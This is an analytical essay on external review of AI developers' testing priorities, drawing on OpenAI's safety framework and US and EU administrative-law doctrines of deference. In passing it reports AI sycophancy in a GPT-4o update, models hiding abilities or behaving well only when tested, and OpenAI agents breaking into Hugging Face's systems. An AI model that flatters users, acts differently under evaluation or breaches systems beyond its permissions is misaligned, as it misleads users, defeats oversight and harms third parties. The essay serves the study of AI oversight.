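# How far external auditors should defer to an AI developer's choice of which risks to test

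## What a developer decides when it chooses what to test, and who reviews the choice

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and often during training, to learn whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to do things its makers do not want. Researchers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The company uses the results to decide whether to add safeguards, delay or release. No company can test for everything, so each one sets testing priorities: which model behaviours and risks it tests, how much, and in what order.

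An external reviewer is any outside body that examines this safety work, such as a private auditor, a non-profit evaluator, a government institute or a regulator. It has to decide how far to accept the developer's priorities rather than set its own. Lawyers would call this a question of deference, which means accepting another body's decision because that body made it, without deciding the question again.

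### Two kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one for the risk that a model might give a novice with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon, beyond what that person could have managed with the tools of 2021. Domain experts write questions covering five stages of the work, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Testers also check whether the model can handle practical steps such as ordering precursor materials online. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, to find the most a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to elicit the ability.

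A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has pushed it to its limit. One example is a test for sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or good sense. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) includes flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions in this category. A tester might write a few hundred messages in which people air a grievance or a rash plan, and count how often the model encourages them. Removing the model's refusals would spoil this test, which is meant to observe the version the public will use. The tester also needs a statement of what good behaviour is, which the developer usually writes too. OpenAI's is a public document called the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says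 human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Both kinds of test are less reliable when a model can tell it is being tested, because it may hide an ability or behave well only during the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of the test.

### Why nobody can test everything

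*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that misuse is hard to foresee because what a model can do depends on how users prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software it feeds into. These factors also multiply the number of possible tests. To take invented but modest numbers, a company that wanted to check thirty risks in ten languages, with five sets of tools and four configurations of safeguards, would have 6,000 combinations to test. Each would need many repeated runs because a model's answers vary.

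A test result applies to one version of a model, and an update can make it out of date. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in roughly the model's first year. Each update combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. OpenAI later concluded that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have done harm together.

Time is also short, especially for outsiders. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the model Astra before its release in September 2026. It narrowed its assessment and then got only four days. NPR, which reported the case, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators. Lack of time is a much better excuse for a narrow review by SecureBio than it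 would be for narrow testing by OpenAI, which had the model longer than any outsider.

### From a list of harms to a system card

Ziosi and colleagues set out a risk management process for AI that follows the same sequence as in older industries. A company plans the exercise, identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and severity, evaluates whether it can accept them, and mitigates those it cannot. Identification commonly ends in a risk register, a running list that should also record the assumptions and methods behind it so that others can later trace why an item is there. This early work is often limited for AI, and Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

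From the long list the company draws a short one. A safety framework is a developer's published document stating which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI sets the bar for severe harm at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

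- plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to the harm;
- measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for harm;
- severe, by the definition above;
- net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: the harm strikes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

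Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI left others out for different reasons. It put nuclear weapons on a secondary list for further research because it says nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own went on the same list because the account of how it would cause harm was not yet developed enough. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether because it says persuasion does not fit the criteria, and it handles that risk through usage rules, research and monitoring for misuse.

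A reviewer might accept some of these reasons and doubt others. The requirement that a risk be measurable seems to me the weakest guide to danger, because it selects risks partly by how ready the tests are. It is defensible in practice, since a threshold that nobody can measure cannot trigger anything. Ziosi and colleagues make a related complaint about capability thresholds in general, which they consider poorly suited to risks that do not show up in a model's performance, such as risks to fundamental rights.

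The test plan follows from the short list. Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests with score levels set in advance. If the results leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its faults. OpenAI also sets priorities within a category, putting biological tests ahead of chemical ones and using the biological results as the indicator for both. Staff compile the results into a report, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

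When the company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model and its test results. NPR found that details of how the company reached those results can be scant. Readers also can't learn from a list of completed tests which risks the company considered but decided not to test.

These arrangements keep changing. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, a month after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the European Union's code of practice, that only partly overlaps with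 the older framework, so a reviewer who asks for the company's list of risks may have to specify which document they mean.

### Three things a reviewer might accept

A reviewer can defer to a developer on which risks the developer tests, how it tests them, and how it interprets the results. In the biological example, the developer chooses to track biological weapons and leave out persuasion. Its method consists of the set of questions, the removal of refusals and the supporting software. It then judges whether a given score amounts to real help for a novice. OpenAI made a similar judgement about cyberattacks in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that, after further evaluations, the company now believed the model met its highest threshold for cyberattack capability, which called for stronger safeguards.

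Method and interpretation get much of the attention, and technical reviewers are comfortable assessing them. This section covers the choice of risks because a reviewer can check method and interpretation flawlessly and still miss a harm that the developer didn't test for.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, or eager to please. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Before launch, the standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. A reviewer at that stage could have confirmed that every test was sound and every score correctly read without learning anything about sycophancy, because OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it.

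OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, but it also misread the evidence it had, launching the update after some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the episode as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely. Staff had discussed sycophancy for a while, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, which makes its absence from the release tests more interesting to a reviewer. OpenAI did test for hallucination and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. A reviewer who wants to understand a developer's priorities therefore has to ask both whether a test existed and whether a bad result could have stopped the release.

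### Deference, reliance and the kind of review

Deference is easy to confuse with reliance, which means using another party's test results as evidence in place of one's own. A reviewer can do either without the other. If it decides for itself that biological risk matters most, then checks the developer's biological tests and uses those scores to save time, it is relying on the developer without deferring to it. A reviewer that accepts the developer's list of risks and reruns every test itself uses none of the developer's results, but it has still deferred on the most important question, which is what risks to test.

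The type of review also matters. An audit against a standard checks whether a model or a company meets a stated requirement, while an open-ended evaluation searches for harms without a fixed list. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, places reviews on a scale between these two types, from free exploration, through work within a set list of harms and close study of a single harm, to measurement against one defined metric. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is at the narrow end because it requires independent audits that measure a specific form of bias. Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, considers the law excellent for comparing companies but poorly suited to finding new kinds of discrimination.

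An auditor who tests only for compliance with the developer's own safety framework has accepted the developer's choice of risks before starting work. The audit can still establish whether the developer's safety claims are true, where a safety claim is a specific statement about its model or safeguards that evidence can support or refute. But it cannot show whether the developer made the right claims. Open-ended work can show this, though Bogen warns that its results are harder to defend as conclusive, and that an institution exploring its own products has great latitude to avoid awkward topics.

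### Who the reviewers are, and what they can compel

Most outside testing before release depends on an agreement with the developer. The evaluator, whether a consulting firm or a non-profit such as METR, can demand only what the contract grants. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI brings in third parties to test capabilities when it deems that a deployment warrants it and such testing is available and feasible, so the developer also decides whether there is a reviewer at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

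In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported the first such contracts at OpenAI in November 2026. Even when the terms are generous, the evaluator's rights come from the contract, including what it may publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

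Much therefore depends on who sets the scope, meaning the risks, models, systems and time period that a review covers. Bogen judges a reviewer's independence partly by whether the developer controls which systems the reviewer sees, what it may ask and what it may disclose. A reviewer that could not examine part of the question can at least report this as a scope limitation.

Academics and civil-society groups that have no agreement with the developer can investigate whatever they like, but usually only in the product available to the public. They can embarrass the developer by publishing their findings, but they cannot demand an unreleased model or an internal risk register. A government institute has public money and standing, and sometimes expertise that private evaluators lack, but without a statutory right to access, it too has to ask.

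A statute can put a private auditor in a much stronger position. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms and search engines, requires annual independent audits and, as Bogen describes it, expects companies to hand over all the data the audit needs. Whether AI developers face similar requirements varies by jurisdiction.

Depending on the statute, regulators and public prosecutors can demand documents, impose penalties or go to court, which are powers that no contract confers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. Such a suit comes after the harm, and it can address a company's testing priorities only if a legal duty covers them. Public agencies also have to set priorities, since they never have the staff to pursue every violation.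 Lawyers call the freedom to choose which violations to pursue "enforcement discretion", and courts have spent decades working out how closely to review it.

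## How courts review an agency's choice of what to pursue

American courts barely review some agency choices and examine others closely, depending mainly on the kind of choice and how much guidance the legislature gave the agency. The basic statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, lets people harmed by a federal agency's action or inaction ask a court to set the decision aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The Act exempts decisions that the law commits to the agency's discretion, and the most deferential rule in the field grew out of that exemption. All of these rules concern public bodies with legal duties, which matters when applying them to a private company.

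### Refusing to enforce

*Heckler v. Chaney* began when prisoners whom Oklahoma and Texas planned to execute by lethal injection petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had approved the drugs for medical uses, but the prisoners alleged that nobody had tested them for executions and that untrained staff were unlikely to cause a quick and painless death with them. They asked the FDA to put warnings on the labels, tell manufacturers and prison administrators not to use the drugs for executions, seize supplies from state prisons and recommend prosecutions. The FDA's commissioner refused. He thought the agency's jurisdiction was unclear, and said he would decline to act even if it were clear, because the FDA generally brought such proceedings only over a serious danger to public health or a blatant scheme to defraud.

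The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, found the FDA's refusal irrational, partly because the agency had assumed jurisdiction over drugs used to euthanize animals. All the justices of the Supreme Court voted to reverse. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, Rehnquist (1985) held for the Court that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. He reasoned that if a statute offers no meaningful standard for judging how an agency uses its discretion, a court cannot tell whether the agency abused it.

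Rehnquist gave several reasons for the presumption. An agency has to consider whether a violation occurred, whether its resources would do more good elsewhere, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies, and whether it has enough resources to bring the case at all. He thought agencies "far better equipped than the courts" to weigh all this. He added that an agency that doesn't act generally uses no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, which courts often have to protect. When an agency does act, the action gives a court something definite to examine. Finally, he compared the refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which American law has long left to the executive branch.

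Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but rejected the majority's presumption against review. He would have reviewed the FDA's decision to put other problems ahead of one that affected about 200 people, and found it reasonable. He objected that the majority's rule would shield a refusal to act from review even if the agency's claim of limited resources was a sham or an official had acted out of spite. This seems a good objection to the argument from expertise, since a court can defer to a budget decision and still check that the agency actually made one.

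Marshall also doubted the comparison with prosecutors. A prosecutor usually decides whether to punish something that has already happened, while people who ask an agency to enforce drug or nuclear safety law usually want it to prevent an injury. He cited legal historians who suggest that prosecutors in England and America acquired their discretion largely because private citizens could bring prosecutions themselves. Under most regulatory statutes, private citizens cannot bring enforcement actions themselves.

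### What overcomes the presumption

Congress can displace the presumption by telling an agency when to act. The labour statute in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975) required the Secretary of Labor to investigate a union member's complaint about an election and to sue if he found probable cause. A court could review his refusal to sue because the statute specified when he had to do so. The food and drug statute gave the FDA no comparable instruction. The prisoners pointed to its provision that violators "shall be imprisoned", but Rehnquist saw no sign that Congress had meant to require prosecution of every violation.

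The prisoners also relied on a policy statement in which the FDA had described itself as "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses of drugs. Rehnquist found the statement unhelpful because it was vague, concerned prescribing by physicians, and was attached to a rule that the FDA never adopted. He left open whether an agency's properly adopted rules might give courts a standard to apply. Marshall went further, saying that an agency could narrow its discretion through consistent practice and arguably should not depart from that practice without explanation.

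In a footnote, Rehnquist left open whether courts could review two kinds of decisions that the case did not present. One was a refusal to act based solely on an agency's belief that it lacked jurisdiction. The other was a decision by an agency that had "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicated its statutory responsibilities. He noted that the statute in question might show that Congress had not left such decisions to the agency. Justice William Brennan, who joined the opinion, added cases in which an agency refuses to enforce a regulation still in effect, violates constitutional rights or takes a bribe. Sunstein (1985), in *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, also offered several grounds on which courts could still review a failure to enforce.

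Rehnquist's example of abdication was *Adams v. Richardson*, a 1973 D.C. Circuit decision. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had kept funding segregated schools and colleges, although the Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred federal money for institutions that discriminated by race. In a passage quoted by the American Immigration Lawyers Association, the judges stressed that the plaintiffs were challenging an alleged general policy of not doing what the statute required, rather than decisions about a few school districts within a generally effective programme. The judges also gave weight to the fact that the department was funding the schools as well as failing to police them.

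Courts usually respect an agency's choice to pursue some violators and leave others alone. To show abdication, a plaintiff therefore needs evidence of something close to a decision to pursue none. The requirement that the agency act "consciously and expressly" makes this harder to prove, because few agencies announce that they have stopped enforcing a law.

### Priorities set out in a policy

*Heckler* involved a single refusal, but agencies also rank whole classes of cases in advance. In September 2021 Secretary of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas issued a memorandum on immigration enforcement. According to *Texas and Louisiana lack right to challenge Biden immigration policy, court rules* (Howe, 2023), it started from the premise that the department could not apprehend and deport all of the more than 11 million people who might be subject to deportation. The memorandum gave priority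 to suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had recently entered unlawfully. Texas and Louisiana sued, arguing that the policy conflicted with two statutes covering the arrest of a broader group (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides United States v. Texas*, 2023).

The states lost 8–1 because they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. *United States v. Texas, Explained* (Ray, 2023) traces this to a tradition of deference to the executive's discretion over prosecution, under which courts could not recognise the injuries the states claimed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the executive branch never has enough resources to pursue everyone who breaks the law (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Supreme Court allows Biden policy on deportations to stand*). Three justices agreed that the states lacked standing but gave a different reason, and Justice Samuel Alito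 dissented.

The Court did not decide whether the priorities complied with the two statutes, so the case is poor authority for the claim that a published ranking is lawful. It mainly shows how hard it is to find someone entitled to challenge such a ranking. Kavanaugh also indicated that courts might still hear other suits, including claims of discriminatory prosecution and cases in which Congress has expressly authorised a challenge. Courts might also review an agency that had wholly abandoned its statutory responsibilities, but Texas and Louisiana did not argue that this had happened.

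### How much an agency has to study

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* is a closer parallel to choosing which risks to test, because the parties disagreed about which effects an agency had to examine before approving a project. The coalition, a group of Utah counties, wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the Uinta Basin to the national network, so that crude oil could reach refineries in Louisiana, Texas and elsewhere. The railway needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must write an environmental impact statement before it approves a major project with significant effects, but it does not have to choose the least harmful option.

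The Board's statement ran to more than 3,600 pages. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), the Board acknowledged that the line would foreseeably increase oil production, and it estimated the greenhouse gases from burning the fuel. It did not analyse in detail the emissions and other damage from drilling and refining, explaining that it had no power over either activity. A railway generally has to carry whatever cargo customers bring, and the Board has no say in where the cargo ends up.

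Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. They argued that the Board had failed to take a "hard look" at the railway's impacts, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). In 2023 the D.C. Circuit agreed that the statement was deficient because it did not estimate the effects of extra drilling and refining, and threw out both the statement and the railway's approval.

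In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Supreme Court reversed the lower court 8–0 in May 2025 (SCOTUSblog, 2025). Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices, held that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and content of an environmental impact statement. Agencies may draw a "manageable line" around what they study (quoted in Zeeh, 2026), and courts should accept that line if it falls within a broad zone of reasonableness. Columbia Law School reads this deference as covering nearly every decision in preparing the statement, including its level of detail, which effects count as significant and which alternatives to compare.

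Kavanaugh also made it harder to overturn an approval because of a gap in the impact statement. A court should ask whether the agency's final decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, and consider the quality of the statement only as far as it bears on that question. The National Law Review notes that a statement that "falls short in some respects" does not necessarily give a court reason to cancel the approval.

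The Board's second argument did not depend on deference. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Court had held that an agency is not the legally relevant cause of an effect it has no power to prevent. The Board could not stop drilling in the basin or turn down a railway because of its cargo, so on this view it had no duty to study drilling, however foreseeable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, decided the case on this ground and gave the agency no special deference. Kavanaugh also considered the Board's position clearly reasonable, writing that the question was "not close".

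The Board would thus have won under either approach, so the case is weak evidence of how courts would apply substantial deference to an agency that left out a harm it could prevent. Kavanaugh accepted that agencies may sometimes have to study effects that appear later or beyond a project's boundaries, and may also have to consider a closely connected project, such as a housing development built next to a ski resort at the same time. Columbia Law School argues that the Bureau of Land Management, which leases public land for oil and gas, should still have to account for emissions from burning the fuel, because its mandate is broad and it can consider those emissions in deciding whether to lease. It also argues that courts should still intervene when an agency has missed something major or acted in bad faith.

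That may be an optimistic reading. Kavanaugh also wrote, in sweeping terms, that the act does not require an agency to evaluate a separate project. Columbia Law School treats such passages as remarks that do not bind later courts, but concedes that some lower courts may take them as a signal to scrutinize agencies less. In the subtitle of *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Glicksman (2025) objects that sweeping deference has suddenly become a "bedrock principle."

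The reason for such broad deference is disputed too. The majority feared that aggressive review was delaying projects. Columbia Law School responds that agencies already won most of these cases. It cites a study by John Ruple and Kayla Race, who found that only one in 450 decisions under the act led to litigation between 2001 and 2013. The figure weakens the majority's case but does not refute it, because an agency that fears a suit can write a longer statement even if nobody sues.

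### Refusing to make a rule

An agency has less freedom when it refuses to make a rule that someone has formally requested. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), private organisations had petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires standards for any air pollutant from new cars that, in the agency's judgment, contributes to pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger health or welfare. The EPA answered that carbon dioxide was not an air pollutant under the act. It added that even if it had the power to regulate, doing so would be unwise because regulation would interfere with the president's voluntary programmes and might weaken his position in negotiations with developing countries.

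Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a five-justice majority, accepted that agencies have broad discretion over how to use their limited resources, and that this discretion is greatest when they decide not to enforce. But refusals to make rules are less frequent, depend more often on law than on facts, and come with a public explanation. The petitioners also had a legal right to ask for a rule. He therefore thought courts could review the refusal, though he described the review as "extremely limited" and "highly deferential".

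The EPA lost anyway. Stevens held that greenhouse gases plainly fell within the act's definition of a pollutant. The EPA could then decline to regulate only if it found that they did not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they did. Foreign policy and voluntary programmes had nothing to do with that question. Scientific uncertainty could justify declining only if it was so profound that the agency could not form a judgment, and the agency then had to say so. The Court required the EPA to base its reasons for action or inaction on the statute, but did not order it to regulate cars.

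Justice Antonin Scalia raised a serious objection in his dissent. He argued that the act told the EPA what to consider when it made a judgment but did not limit its reasons for postponing one. In his view, the majority had turned a rule about how to make a judgment into a rule about when to make it. The majority's approach has the advantage that an agency cannot avoid an inconvenient finding simply by declining to investigate.

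### Hard-look review

In hard-look review, a court asks whether an agency considered the important aspects of a problem and gave reasons that fit the evidence. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), about a federal rule that would have made carmakers fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration withdrew the rule in 1981, before it took effect. The agency had learned that carmakers planned to use automatic belts in almost all new cars, and that drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. It concluded that the rule might save few lives for its cost.

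The Supreme Court held the withdrawal arbitrary. Even if the agency was right about the belts, it had never considered requiring airbags, which it had itself previously judged effective. Justice Byron White identified four faults that make a decision arbitrary:

- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
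- its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it;
- the decision is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor the agency's expertise can account for it.

White also held that a court may not replace the agency's judgment with its own, or supply a good reason that the agency never gave. He did not require agencies to examine every conceivable alternative, but airbags were an obvious omission because the existing rule already offered them as a way to comply. The justices all agreed about the airbags but split 5–4 over the belts. The majority thought the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly, since a belt that fastens itself stays fastened until someone undoes it, so passengers who did nothing would remain protected.

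The second fault matters most to anyone reviewing a list of priorities, because it is the one that can cover something missing from the list. The court must still decide what counts as important. An omission is easiest to show when the agency's own records mention the matter, as they did with airbags, and much harder to show when nobody inside the agency raised it.

### Changes of position and false reasons

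Until 2004, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not treat a single passing swear word on television as indecent. It later applied its new, stricter policy to two Fox broadcasts of music awards. An appeals court in New York ruled that the FCC had not adequately explained the change. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court reversed 5–4 and held that a change of policy does not by itself call for stricter review. The agency must show that it knows it is changing position, that the statute permits the new policy, and that it has good reasons for it, but it need not prove that those reasons are better than the reasons for the old policy.

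Scalia, who wrote the opinion, required a fuller explanation when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or when people have come to rely seriously on the old policy. An agency that drops a priority because money is short may therefore need only a brief explanation. If it drops the priority because the danger has turned out to be small, it must address its earlier finding that the danger was large.

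A well-argued reason can still be false. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, then Secretary of Commerce, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal documents suggested that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it before the Justice Department did.

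In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts found that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could support his choice to add a citizenship question to the census, but sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed "contrived". Courts seldom go this far. They normally judge an agency on the reasons and records it puts forward, and they allow officials to have unstated motives as well. Here the explanation differed too much from the documents for the Court to accept it. The challengers could show this only because they had obtained internal records beyond those the department first produced, so a reviewer who sees only the official explanation will rarely be able to detect a pretext.

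### Legal questions after *Loper Bright*

Under the least deferential approach, a court gives an agency's opinion only as much weight as its persuasiveness justifies. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas meatpacking plant sought overtime pay for the time they spent waiting on the premises, several nights a week, in case of fire. The official in charge of federal wage law had published his views on when waiting counts as work, but no statute made them binding. Justice Robert Jackson held that their weight depended on the thoroughness of the official's consideration, the validity of his reasoning, his consistency over time, and anything else that gave his views the "power to persuade". A court that accepts an opinion on these terms is closer to relying on it than deferring to it.

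For forty years courts often went further than this. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if they would have read it differently. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still treat an agency's view as informative, much as Jackson did.

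Courts can still defer to an agency's choice of priorities, because that choice is usually not a decision about what a statute means. In his *Loper Bright* opinion, Roberts recognised that Congress often gives agencies discretion. A court must then independently decide the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. *Seven County* followed the same division a year later. According to JD Supra, Kavanaugh acknowledged that agencies get no deference on statutory interpretation, but required substantial deference to the Board because it was exercising discretion that a statute had granted. Zeeh likewise describes the meaning of the act as a legal question for the judges and the amount of detail in the impact statement as a factual matter for the Board.

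It is not always clear whether a question concerns the limits of a statute or the sensible use of an agency's time. "Which effects must we study?" can be either. Columbia Law School points out that Kavanaugh at one point deferred to the Board even on the extent of its legal authority, which is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*. The questions in *Massachusetts* are easier to separate. A court today would decide for itself whether carbon dioxide is a pollutant and which reasons the act allows, then review deferentially how the agency weighed the permitted reasons.

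*Loper Bright* also leaves *Heckler* in place, though it weakens one of the minor arguments for it. Rehnquist had likened the presumption to courts' general practice of deferring to an agency's reading of its own statute, a practice that *Loper Bright* ended. His main arguments, about resources and expertise, did not depend on that comparison.

### The European rule on complaints

European Union law has dealt with the same problem by requiring the agency to give reasons for its choice. Automec, an Italian car dealer, complained to the European Commission that BMW's Italian subsidiary had broken competition law by refusing to supply it after their contract ended. The Commission declined to pursue the complaint because an Italian court was already hearing the dispute and could apply the same law.

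In *Automec v Commission* (*Automec II*, 1992), the Court of First Instance held that the European Commission may prioritise complaints according to the Community interest. It can consider how much the alleged infringement matters to the common market, how likely it is to prove the infringement, and how large an investigation it would need. But the Commission must first examine each complaint carefully. If it rejects one, it must give its factual and legal reasons for doing so, and cannot simply cite the Community interest. Judges then check the decision for errors of law or fact, manifest errors of assessment and misuse of powers.

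Automec lost, as the prisoners did in *Heckler*, but it received an explanation that a court had examined. The European rule lets the Commission rank its work and still gives the complainant a way to discover a bad reason. Marshall wanted something similar in American law, and *Automec II* is some evidence that courts can review an agency's priorities without setting them. Such review also takes agency time, because staff have to read each complaint closely enough to explain why it ranks low.

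The table lists the American rules roughly from most to least deferential, followed by the European one. *Fox* and *Department of Commerce* apply the same standard as *State Farm*, so they are not separate steps in that order.

| Doctrine | What the court reviews | How closely | What defeats deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) | A refusal to enforce | Presumes no review | Statutory instructions on when to act; possibly abdication or a refusal based only on lack of jurisdiction |
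| *United States v. Texas* (2023) | A state's right to challenge enforcement priorities | Usually stops at standing | Possibly discrimination, express permission from Congress to sue, or wholesale abandonment of a duty |
| *Seven County* (2025) | The scope and detail of an environmental study | Substantial deference | A choice outside the zone of reasonableness, or a final decision without a reasonable explanation |
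| *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) | A refusal to make a rule after a petition | Narrow review of the reasons | Reasons that have no basis in the statute |
| *State Farm* (1983) | The reasoning behind a decision | Hard look, without substituting the court's judgment | Any of White's four faults |
| *FCC v. Fox* (2009) | A change of policy | Same standard as for a new policy | An unacknowledged change, or silence about contrary findings or serious reliance |
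| *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) | Whether the stated reason is genuine | Usually accepts it, but looks further on strong evidence | A contrived reason |
| *Skidmore* (1944) | An agency's non-binding opinion | Gives it the weight it earns | Thin consideration, weak reasoning or inconsistency |
| *Loper Bright* (2024) | The meaning of a statute and the limits of discretion | Independent judgment | No deference on meaning; discretion within the limits still gets deferential review |
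| *Automec II* (1992) | The European Commission's rejection of a complaint | Checks the reasons for legal, factual and manifest errors | Careless examination, missing reasons or misuse of powers |

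## Whether the case for deference holds for a private developer

Judges usually defer to an agency's priorities because the agency knows more than they do, has too little money to pursue everything, doesn't coerce anyone when it declines to act, and answers to elected officials for what it neglects. Some of these reasons apply much better than others to a developer choosing which risks to test.

### Expertise

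Rehnquist's argument from expertise in *Heckler* depends heavily on its comparison of agencies with courts, whose judges are generalists. During the deliberations over *Chevron*, a case full of technical argument about emissions, Justice Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

An external reviewer of an AI model usually has some relevant expertise, and whether the reviewer or the developer has more of it depends on the risk. A non-profit that tests for biological risk, for example, may employ people who know more about pathogens than anyone at the developer but less about how the developer trained the model.

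Expertise also settles only part of the choice. Technical experts can assess whether a model can help a novice rescue a failed laboratory procedure. But OpenAI's threshold for severe harm depends on how much different harms matter, and machine-learning researchers have no special authority to judge that. An agency's statute gives it at least a rough answer, while a developer often decides for itself.

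Experts can also misjudge risks that threaten them directly. *Regulation as Delegation* (Bamberger, 2006), a law review article about firms that regulators trust to manage their own risks, gives the example of Long Term Capital Management, an investment fund that two Nobel-winning economists helped lead. The fund failed because it systematically underestimated its risks, and its failure also threatened its lenders.

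### Scarce resources

The legislature sets an agency's budget, and money the agency spends on one violation can't go to another. A developer decides for itself how much to spend on testing, and it can use what it saves for anything else it wants. It also sets the launch date, so a shortage of time may be its own doing. Some shortages are real, such as the shortage of people who can design a good test for biological weapons. A reviewer can check a claim of scarcity by asking which test the developer would have run next and what that test would have required. The claim is weak if the test needed only an afternoon of computing time.

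There is good evidence that an agency short of resources can choose its targets well. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at one group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of sending inspectors where it suspected trouble. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants in Gujarat, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials.

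Doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that, for the same reason, the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost plants about half as much as an ordinary one.

Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator picks its targets to separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of losing discretion. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plants as when the same number of inspections were assigned at random. That figure depends on the model as well as the experiment. The regulator also had poor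 information about pollution, so better information could have improved its targeting further.

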